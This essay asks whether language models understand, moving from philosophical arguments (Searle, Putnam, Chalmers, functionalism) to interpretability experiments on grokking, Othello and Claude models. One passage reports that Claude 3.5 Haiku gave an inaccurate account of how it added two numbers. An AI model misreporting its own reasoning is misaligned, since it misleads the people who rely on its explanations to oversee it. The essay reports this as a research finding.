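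If comprehension means an ability, having a stake in the outcome matters only to the extent that it improves performance. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that any agent, natural or artificial, able to generalize to a wide range of tasks must have a model of the world encoded in its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The proof does not establish whether or how the agent uses it as a model, and it does not require the tasks to come from the agent's own needs. The paper also treats the complexity and openness of the real world as limits on how accurate such a model can become, so it does not guarantee that engineers can build such an agent for every domain.

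If comprehension requires an internal model, how a system acquires that model could matter even if the system needs no stake in it. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) argues that generative AI is trained very differently from the way organisms learn how the world works. On this account, people's language grows out of their models of the physical and social world, whereas a language model starts with text. This difference is a good reason to expect gaps in what a language model learns. But a model with gaps may still be accurate about arches, and researchers can look for the gaps without deciding whether the system is alive.

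The biological argument is strongest if comprehension means a conscious grasp. Hunger and pain are among the clearest examples of experience, and both concern the state of a living body. If all experience grew out of feelings like these, a system without metabolism might have no experience. Bishop and Nasuto hold a similar view, but they have not shown that the experience of following a proof depends on metabolism as hunger does.

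They also accept that a non-biological system could be conscious if it had the right self-maintaining dynamics. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) makes a similar argument about general intelligence, suggesting that a system living in a large world is more likely to come from a biology laboratory than from current work on AI. So the biological argument, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's, allows that something people make could comprehend.

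But such a system would need much more than closure to comprehend. If chemists built an artificial cell that made all its own parts, it would be complex in Rosen's sense, but it would presumably understand arches no better than a bacterium does.

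## Can computation carry meaning at all?

An older argument against machine understanding holds that a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes, and that this never gives them meaning. The argument does not depend on life or complexity. Philosophers call the arrangement of symbols syntax and their meaning semantics. If syntax cannot produce semantics, a larger language model understands no more than a small one, even though it manipulates more symbols.

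### The Chinese room

The best-known version comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI", in contrast to "weak AI", which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind.

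Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he receives batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to symbols of certain shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands out the answers. With a good enough rule book, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also receives stories in English and answers questions about them in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories. In answering the Chinese questions, he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that a computer would not understand the Chinese stories either.

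Bishop summarizes the argument that Searle built on this:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
2. Programs are formal, meaning that they respond only to the form of symbols.
3. Minds have content, meaning that thoughts are about things.
4. So programs are not minds.

The Chinese Room argument is meant to show that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broader one. The narrow conclusion is that running a program can make a computer appear to understand language but does not produce understanding. The broader conclusion is that human minds are not computer-like systems. Someone who doubts that language models understand language needs only the narrow conclusion.

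Schank's group wrote its rules by hand, whereas a network's weights come from training. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco argue that this makes no difference. A rule such as "if A, then B" is a special case of a statistical model, one in which B is certain given A, so learning systems include rule-based ones. This proves little by itself, since straight lines are special cases of curves, yet curves can do things straight lines cannot. They argue more convincingly that a network also carries out an algorithm, so Searle could work through a forward pass with pencil and paper.

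GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion weights for each token. At one multiplication per second, without breaks, Searle would take about 5,500 years to produce one token. This is a reason to distrust the picture of a man leafing through a ledger. Nobody has experienced a process like the one that would produce fluent Chinese, so our feeling that it contains no understanding is weak evidence. The slowness does not refute Searle's argument, though, because a process does not lose meaning by being slow.

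### The systems reply

Many AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. They said the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, just as an English speaker understands English even though no single neuron in the speaker's brain does.

Searle answered that the man could memorize everything, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would still not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the system would not understand it either, because the system would be just a part of him.

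This conclusion does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person cannot. The immune system, for example, can distinguish two strains of a virus that the person cannot tell apart.

Searle anticipated something like this. Some of his opponents said that the man would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that if suitable inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand too, since one can also describe digestion as information processing.

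Searle is right that good answers do not prove understanding. Anyone who argues that the system must understand because it answers well assumes what he has to prove. But Searle makes the same mistake about the Chinese subsystem, because he describes what it knows from the point of view of the man, and nobody disputes that the man doesn't understand Chinese. To answer Searle's objection that a stomach can also be described as processing information, his opponents have to say what internal organization an understanding system has and a stomach lacks.

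Other researchers proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and motors. Searle replied that the man in the room could receive symbols from the camera and hand out symbols that move the robot's legs without knowing it. Another proposal was to simulate every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man turning valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to produce thoughts.

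If this is correct, even an exact simulation of a complex brain would understand nothing, and the distinction between complicated and complex programs would not matter. But Searle called brains machines, and he left open whether a different chemistry could also produce understanding, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis.

The comparison with photosynthesis shows the main weakness of Searle's position. A computer simulating a leaf makes no sugar, but one simulating a pocket calculator does add. Searle's position requires understanding to be like making sugar, while his opponents' requires it to be like adding. The Chinese room argument could settle the question only if the man's failure to understand Chinese were good evidence that the whole system doesn't understand it. Searle also does not explain which of the brain's causal powers produce understanding,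 so it is hard to check whether a computer lacks them.

### Dancing with pixies

Bishop adds his own argument, "dancing with pixies", which concerns consciousness. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick had claimed that his small robots, whose neural networks had about as many neurons as a slug's brain, were as conscious as a slug. Bishop's answer builds on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument.

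Bishop starts with a simple machine that Turing described in 1950. It has one arm, which moves one step at each tick of a clock, from 12 o'clock to 4 o'clock, then to 8 o'clock, then back to 12. These three positions are the states Q1, Q2 and Q3. An ordinary digital counter goes through the same sequence of states if 0 stands for Q1, 1 for Q2, 2 for Q3, 3 for Q1 again, and so on.

A machine that responds to inputs is harder to match, because it could go through many different sequences. Turing's machine had a brake that could hold the arm in place. But for someone who already knows when the brake was on, only one sequence remains. If it was on for the first tick and off afterwards, this mapping works:

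| Counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's machine | Q1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 |

Anything whose exact physical state never repeats could serve in place of a counter. Putnam argued that a rock qualifies, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. A real computer has finite memory, so it has a finite number of states. One could therefore record all the inputs to Warwick's robot for ten minutes, list the states its program went through, and map each of those states onto a state of the rock.

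Bishop concludes that if the robot is conscious merely because its program goes through those states, the rock is conscious too, and so is practically everything else. He finds this absurd, so he denies that running a program can make anything conscious. According to the philosopher Shagrir, Searle similarly argued in 1992 that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

### What it takes to run a program

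Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the rock does not run the program. For a system to run a program, its states must reliably cause one another. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for Q1, however it got there, it must move to a state that stands for Q2. The rock fails this test because a passing cloud would have sent it into a different state. The program's rules must also hold for states that never came up. Turing's machine would have stopped if somebody had applied the brake at the third tick, but nothing in the rock corresponds to this, because the mapping covers only one run of the program.

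Chalmers concedes that simple objects can pass this test for programs without inputs. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can write [i, j] for clock state i with dial setting j, and map [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the program's actual run. If that run misses some state, we map [1, 2] to the missing state, and [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to the states that would follow it. Further dial settings cover any states still left out. All the program's rules now hold reliably, so any object with a clock and a dial runs every program that has no inputs.

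In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) avoids this result by requiring more internal structure. He uses "combinatorial-state automata", in which the overall state is a list of smaller states. Each item must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program's rules specify. A memory of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible overall states, and the rules have to hold for all of them. A computer meets this requirement because engineers wired it to, whereas a rock would meet it only by an incredible coincidence.

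Some philosophers think this account still lets in too much. Curtis Brown argues that a finite automaton of this kind with no inputs still has trivial implementations, much like the ones Chalmers wanted to exclude. Shagrir worries that one physical system might implement several automata at once, and so have several minds if the right program is enough for a mind. These are problems for a general theory of computation, but Brown's objection concerns programs without inputs, and people use language models by giving them inputs that nobody listed beforehand. Nobody could use a rock this way, because they would have to know all the questions before mapping the rock's states to the program's.

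Bishop has argued in other work that unused possibilities cannot affect experience. Suppose engineers delete every branch of the robot's program that it will not use in the next ten minutes. During that time the robot will go through exactly the same states as it would have with the full program, so it is hard to see how the deleted branches could have contributed to what it feels. This argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that programs produce consciousness.

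The same reasoning does not work if comprehension is an ability or an internal model. Suppose a student is about to be asked some questions about arches, and a surgeon first removes whatever in her brain would have let her answer any others. The surgery would not change her answers, but she would no longer understand arches, because what a system understands depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances.

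### Meaning from roles

If Chalmers's reply works, it establishes that whether a physical system runs a program is an objective fact. It does not explain how the program's states could mean anything. Functionalists try to explain this in terms of what the states do.

One can define the states of a turnstile by their roles. When it is locked, a push does nothing and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. This defines both states by their inputs, their outputs and each other, without mentioning what the turnstile is made of. Functionalists think one can define mental states the same way, although there are far more of them. Seeing or hearing rain typically causes the belief that it is raining. This belief leads to others, such as the belief that the washing is getting wet, and together with a wish to stay dry it makes a person take an umbrella.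 On this view, any state with this role is the belief that it is raining, whether it consists of activity in neurons or in transistors.

Unlike behaviourists, who consider only inputs and outputs, functionalists also consider the states in between, so they can agree with Searle that a good conversation does not prove understanding. They can also explain why his stomach doesn't understand stories, because none of its states are related to one another in the way that beliefs about restaurants and hamburgers are.

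Philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and Ned Block applied this idea to meaning, in a theory called conceptual-role semantics. On this theory, the meaning of a word or internal symbol depends on what leads someone to use it and what they infer from it. The clearest case is "and". If someone infers "P & Q" whenever they accept both P and Q, and infers each of P and Q whenever they accept "P & Q", then & means "and" for them. Most words have messier roles. Someone who knows what "arch" means will infer from "this is an arch" that it has supports and an opening, and that it may fall without the supports.

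The theory answers part of Searle's argument. He thinks the symbols in the room have meaning only for the people who interpret them. But the relations among the symbols restrict what they can mean, and these relations exist whether or not anyone interprets them. Someone who tried to read the Chinese answers about restaurants as moves in a game of chess would soon have to invent a new exception for every symbol. Codebreakers rely on the same restriction, since a long coded message nearly always has only one solution that makes sense.

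Relations among symbols may not be enough to determine what the symbols refer to. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. The word "water" could play the same role in its inhabitants' thinking as it does in ours, yet refer to a different substance. Many supporters of conceptual roles therefore hold that meaning also depends on causal links between symbols and things.

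Søgaard's defence of language models also has two parts. In the 2022 article to which Landgrebe and Smith replied, he argued that transformers can learn inferential semantics, meaning how words and sentences bear on one another. He also argued that they can learn referential semantics, which connects words to things, even without labelled examples.

Suppose a language model represents three words as points at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another, and an image model represents three types of object as points at the same distances. Only one way of pairing the words with the objects preserves all the distances. Real distances match only roughly, but there are thousands of words to compare. Researchers have used similar methods to match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary.

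If the distances were 4, 4 and 3, two pairings would fit equally well, and somebody would have to supply at least one correct pair. The method also needs the image model, whose states already depend on what is in front of a camera. So Søgaard explains how a language model could gain reference with little extra help, but not how it could gain reference from text alone.

Landgrebe and Smith regard inferential semantics as syntax under a new name. A functionalist can reply that the name does not matter if the states are related in the right way, but must then specify those relations.

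### Systematic understanding

Freeborn gives the most detailed answer for neural networks. On his account, a system S has "systematic understanding" of a property p of some target T to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of S works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
- The model tracks p without memorizing it.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model with T.
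- S can use the model to derive claims about p, at least approximately.

"Adequate" means good enough for the purpose, so a model may simplify a great deal. For a network that recognizes animals in photographs, the bridge principles would include the camera and the rule that turns the network's final numbers into a label. Freeborn counts such a link as part of the system only if it is fixed before use, operates automatically and contributes to what the system can do. Otherwise an observer could credit a system with understanding just by interpreting it cleverly afterwards, as in Putnam's mapping of the rock.

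To test for memorizing, one changes features of a situation that should not affect p and checks that the prediction stays about the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)),

where ω is the original situation, π(ω) the altered one and p̂ the system's prediction. For example, a prediction about an arch's thrust should not change when someone describes the stone as grey instead of brown.

In one of Freeborn's experiments, a small network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learned the shape of a ring doughnut. For each point (x, y, z), it had to calculate

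F = (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7²,

which is zero on the doughnut's surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else. The training data consisted of 262,144 separate points with their values and contained nothing about holes. Yet the surface on which the trained network's output was zero had exactly one hole. Freeborn concludes that the network has some understanding of this property, although it learned only from single points.

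But the network may not meet his condition about deriving claims. A separate procedure extracted the surface and counted the holes. Freeborn sometimes treats this procedure as part of the system and sometimes as a tool of the human investigator. If it is only the investigator's tool, the network derives which points lie on the surface, but not that the shape has a hole.

He also trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It fitted the observations well but had no model of an orbit. The second had to find the parameters of an elliptical orbit. It estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 days and 0.093. This is more like what Kepler did, but Freeborn had built the ellipse into the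 system. He acknowledges that one can question how much credit the system deserves, but notes that Kepler also searched only a limited range of curves.

He concludes that deep learning systems often have real systematic understanding, but that it is usually "fractured". They tend to learn many local regularities instead of a few general principles. Their internal variables often differ from the natural variables of the subject, and small changes to an input can cause unexpected failures. He thinks training encourages this, because once a patchwork of local solutions predicts well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with a more unified solution. He leaves language models for later work, which he thinks should treat two questions separately: whether the models understand language, and whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

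### When is a representation rich enough?

Functionalists claim that sufficiently rich representations could amount to understanding. Conceptual roles and Freeborn's conditions together suggest four requirements for "sufficiently rich".

The system's internal states must mirror the structure of the subject. In a system that comprehends arches, some states should vary with load, span, height and thrust, and these states should relate to one another roughly as the quantities do in the formula for an arch's thrust. The state that varies with height can be the activity of a single neuron or a pattern across many neurons.

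These states must also cause the system's answers. Researchers can often train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. Freeborn stresses that this shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it, just as a driver with an accurate map in the glove compartment may still find the way by following signs. To test whether a network uses its representation of an arch's height, researchers have to change that representation directly, keep the question the same, and check the answer. If the represented height is halved, the predicted thrust should double.

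A representation must carry over to new cases, such as spans that never appeared in training or a problem about a railway viaduct instead of a textbook arch. Otherwise it may reflect only a coincidence in the training data.

Finally, the states must be connected. The representation that the system uses to calculate thrust should also help it explain why a bridge collapsed and advise a builder. Freeborn borrows this idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if it merely joins separate claims, so that evidence for one doesn't support the others. Freeborn treats unity as an ideal of scientific understanding and does not require it for understanding in general. This seems right for complete unity. A mason may understand stone arches very well without realizing that a hanging chain, turned upside down, has a good shape for an arch, although seeing that connection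 would improve the mason's understanding.

None of the four requirements mentions unpredictability, feedback or self-maintenance, so nothing in them excludes a merely complicated system.

### Block's lookup table

Block's 1981 lookup table tests whether these requirements exclude the right things. The table holds every sensible conversation that could fit in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all the lines so far and prints its next line. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster.

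The table would be too large to build, which is a good reason not to think any actual chatbot is one, but Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle. Functionalists can accept that it is, because the table fails their requirements. None of its states vary with the span or height of an arch, and its entries about arches are no more closely connected to each other than to its entries about cheese.

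The table would, however, perfectly pass the test of changing irrelevant features, because it contains a sensible answer to every question in every wording. Stable predictions are not enough, so Freeborn also looks for compression. The compressed description has to describe how the machine works. For example, a table of all products from 1 × 1 to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries but a very short description, because a one-line program can generate it. A machine that stores the table and looks up each product does not use that program.

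Real networks can combine storage with general methods. Freeborn cites studies in which researchers extracted passages of training text word for word from language models, but adds that such copying is very rare compared with everything else the models do.

### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different difficulty in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. Then it cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other. It manages small talk well enough. But when the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller define meaning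 as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that a system trained only on words cannot learn it.

The story supports two claims. One is that a system trained only on text will fail when somebody needs practical help with something new. This seems plausible in the story partly because the octopus has seen only two people's messages. If the cable had also carried every hunting manual ever written, the octopus might have given good advice. People can test how well such a system does.

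The other claim is that the octopus would not understand its advice even if the advice were good, because it has no contact with bears or sticks. But people understand many things they have never encountered. A historian can understand the Black Death without having seen a case of plague. Bender and Koller can answer that she has seen rats and sick people, so some of her words are connected directly with the world, while a system trained only on text has no such words.

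A system trained on text may still have indirect contact with what the text describes. Freeborn mentions theories on which an internal state is about something if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system can use the information. Flatter arches push harder on their supports. If they pushed less hard, engineers would have written different textbooks, and a network trained on those textbooks would have different internal states. Most people's knowledge of the far side of the Moon is similarly indirect, since it depends on photographs that others took. Some information surely gets lost. Text probably conveys how an arch pushes on its supports much better than how coriander tastes. But this suggests that the system understands some subjects better than others, not that it understands nothing.

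A model can also take in more than text. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco describe Flamingo, a 2022 model that answers questions about photographs. The camera causally links the system's internal states to things in the world, which is what Putnam's example of water seemed to require. Searle would object that the pictures are only more symbols for the man in the room. That is true of the man, who doesn't know where the symbols come from, but the system as a whole still has the causal links. Someone who finds these links insufficient must be asking for something more, perhaps awareness of them.

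### Understanding without awareness

Bishop explicitly requires awareness for understanding. If somebody tells Searle a joke in Chinese while he is in the room, a good enough rule book will let him respond appropriately, but he will not get the joke or feel like laughing. Bishop also quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who says that it feels like something to know or mean something, and that without feeling we would be robots that merely act as if they knew. On this view, a system could meet all four requirements for rich representations without understanding anything.

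A joke is an unusually favourable example, because amusement is a feeling. Understanding an arch less obviously involves a particular feeling. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. Many students are sure they understand a subject until they try to explain it. Conversely, Freeborn argues that much human understanding is tacit. A chess grandmaster's moves are guided by a sophisticated model of the game that he cannot fully put into words.

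Harnad and Bishop can accept both points by saying that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and that the grandmaster is conscious even if much of his skill operates outside his awareness. These examples cannot refute them, because everyone we confidently credit with understanding is conscious.

But understanding cannot require constant awareness, because an engineer still understands arches during dreamless sleep. Bishop could reply that she only needs to be capable of thinking about arches consciously. His view would then imply that two systems could have the same internal model, use it in the same way and explain arches equally well, while only the one capable of conscious thought understands them. An examiner could not identify that system with any question about arches. She doesn't face this problem with her students because she assumes they are conscious.

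## What do experiments on the inside of trained models show?

The functionalist required a network's internal states to mirror the subject, cause the answers, carry over to new cases and connect with one another. Researchers can check all four requirements in trained models. They have done so almost completely for a few very small networks, but much less completely for large language models.

### Reading a network and changing it

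Researchers call the numbers that a layer outputs its activations. The simplest type of probe estimates a quantity from them with a linear formula:

estimate = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + b,

where the h's are the activations. Researchers choose the p's and b to fit examples in which they already know the quantity.

Suppose a network that answers questions about arches has a layer of only two units, and the best probe for an arch's height has p₁ = 1, p₂ = 2 and b = 0. Activations of (4, 3) then indicate a height of 10 metres, and (3, 1) a height of 5 metres. If the probe also works for arches that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information about height. A more elaborate probe might compute the height itself, so researchers often fit the same type of probe to an untrained network for comparison.

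To test whether the network uses this information, a researcher asks about a 10-metre arch, overwrites (4, 3) with (3, 1) partway through the forward pass, and lets the later layers continue. If those layers use these activations as the arch's height, the predicted thrust will double. Researchers call such a change an intervention. A cruder intervention, ablation, removes some information to see which abilities get worse. Ablation is less convincing because almost any damage can make a network worse, while random damage is very unlikely to exactly double the thrust.

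### Adding with angles

In the most complete analysis of this kind, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks do the same with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input indicated that 71 comes after 70.

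There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorized these but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly got nearly all of the others right. Nanda and colleagues studied the weights and worked out how the network did this.

The network treats each number as an angle, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as representing numbers by rotations and combining the rotations. The angle for a number n is

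360° × kn/113,

where k is a fixed whole number called a frequency. We can use k = 14 to add 70 and 60, for which the correct answer is 130 − 113 = 17.

Leaving out whole turns, 70 becomes an angle of 242.1° and 60 becomes 156.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle:

- for 70, a cosine of −0.468 and a sine of −0.884
- for 60, a cosine of −0.914 and a sine of 0.405

It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

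cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2°, the angle for 17. Finally, the network gives every possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 38.2°. The number 17 gets cos 0° = 1, the highest possible score.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because 25 has an angle of 35.0° and scores 0.998, almost as high as 17. The network therefore does the calculation with five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 17 totals 5, while 25 totals only about 1.4 because the angle for 25 is far from the right one at two of the other frequencies.

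Nanda and colleagues tested this account. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its errors increased significantly. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with simple trigonometric formulas without changing its accuracy.

This network has structure and uses it, even on thousands of sums that were not in its training data. It also compresses the data by replacing a table of 12,769 answers with five frequencies. But what it learned is extremely narrow. It cannot add 70 and 60 in the ordinary way, count apples or explain what a remainder is. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single simple task, and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder problems.

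They also trained the network with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours compact solutions. Without it or a similar pressure, their networks never got beyond memorizing. This fits Freeborn's suggestion that a network will keep a patchwork of partial solutions if nothing in training pushes it towards a simpler one.

Later researchers found similar methods in other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead to apparently different mechanisms for the same task, and argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. Another group extended the idea from adding numbers to combining permutations, such as swaps of coloured balls. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating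 network that learned to add from pictures of numbers. This network too encodes numbers as periodic features and combines them using trigonometric identities. So the method is not limited to one small transformer, although all of these networks learned tasks with the same kind of neat mathematical structure.

### Othello boards

Unlike clock arithmetic, the game Othello has a board that a network could represent. Two players place discs on the 8 by 8 board and turn over the opposing discs that they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

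"Emergent World Representations" describes a network trained to predict the next move in games of Othello. The researchers trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The probes were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes on an untrained network. The researchers then changed the activations as if one disc had been turned over, and the network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. A list of memorized games would not explain this, because it happened even with boards that no real game could have led to.

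These probes were non-linear, and linear ones did badly at first. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. So a probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong quantity. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard repeated the study with seven language models and found that they too learned the layout of the board. Søgaard also argued with Landgrebe and Smith about whether language models have semantics.

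Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if an internal feature connects the different forms in which something can appear, such as a bridge in English text, French text and a photograph. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts and tracks how things change, as the Othello network does with the board. It has principled understanding if it replaces separate facts with one compact mechanism, as the network for clock arithmetic does.

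The grades are useful because a model can reach different grades in different subjects. Beckmann and Queloz also warn that a model's understanding may be very unlike a person's, because the model often runs several mechanisms in parallel, some of them crude, and combines the results.

### Reasoning in two steps

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied such methods to the company's commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traces how the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and contributed to the answer "Austin". A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which the model could have memorized, also contributed, but more weakly. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

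Researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The model had used parallel mechanisms, and its inaccurate description is a reason not to accept a model's explanations of itself as evidence. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the case to experiments in which people sincerely give false accounts of how they reached a decision.

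The tracing has two major limitations. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a simplified version that only approximates the original. They also found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their examples may be the ones that were easier to explain.

### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues published a larger Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for internal states that a model could put into words, even if it never does. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on two related models.

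Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations of one layer would affect what the model says later. It uses the average

J = E[∂h_final/∂h],

where h stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies instead of one particular context. For each word or piece of a word in the vocabulary, J gives a direction in the activations. If the activations move a little way along the direction for "spider", the model becomes slightly more likely to say "spider" at some point.

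Gurnee and colleagues could then swap one concept for another. If v_s and v_a are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the activations contain amounts c_s and c_a of them, the swap replaces h with

h + (c_s − c_a)(v_a − v_s).

If the amounts were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5, and everything else in the activations stays the same.

One prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the appropriate new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

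Swapping the animals started to work earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth. The gap suggests that the model represents the animal first and uses it to find the number. Similarly, when the larger Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers.

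The study also tested whether the model uses the information that a probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues fitted ordinary probes for the unspoken step in 90 questions, then split each probe into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers kept it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. Most of what a probe detects may therefore contribute little to this type of reasoning.

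### One concept, several uses

A model's representation of a country seems to help it answer more than one kind of question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of France for that of China while a model processed prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

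This is evidence that at least some representations are connected to many uses, which is the fourth requirement. The failures are harder to interpret because the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the model may represent others in ways the lens misses. The lens also produces a list of concepts without the relations between them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs. Comprehending an arch depends mostly on the relations between load, span, height and thrust, so activity on those words alone would not be enough.

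Other tests found that some tasks don't depend on these representations. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" representation was similarly active in both kinds of task, but only the answers about the language and the author depended on it.

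Ablation gave a similar result on a larger scale. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position across a wide band of layers, the model could hardly answer two-step questions. It could still judge whether a review was positive and find answers in a given text. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

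So naming the language of a text and writing in that language depend partly on different mechanisms. Similarly, many fluent speakers cannot state the grammatical rules they follow. Still, because the mechanisms differ, one correct answer does not show that a model will use the same knowledge everywhere.

### Replications and the brain

Nanda, who led the clock-arithmetic study, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request. He says in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his group reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results but is not convinced of every detail about its properties.

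He considers a rival explanation in which the model never takes two steps. A question about the capital of the country that makes champagne might separately activate a general "Frenchness" and the idea of a capital city, which add up to Paris. He thinks this unlikely because swapping the country works earlier than swapping the answer, but in some of the prompts he examined on Qwen the two swaps were about equally effective. The examples that persuade him most are harder to explain this way. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues replaced the rhyme that a model had planned, "fight", with "light", the word before the rhyme changed too, from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

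*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a less favourable result. A self-described beginner tried the lens on two small models from 2019, and it predicted the models' next words worse than an older, simpler method at nearly every layer. This is weak evidence against the main findings, because it tests how well the lens predicts the next words, not what happens after a swap. But it suggests that the lens may not work on every model.

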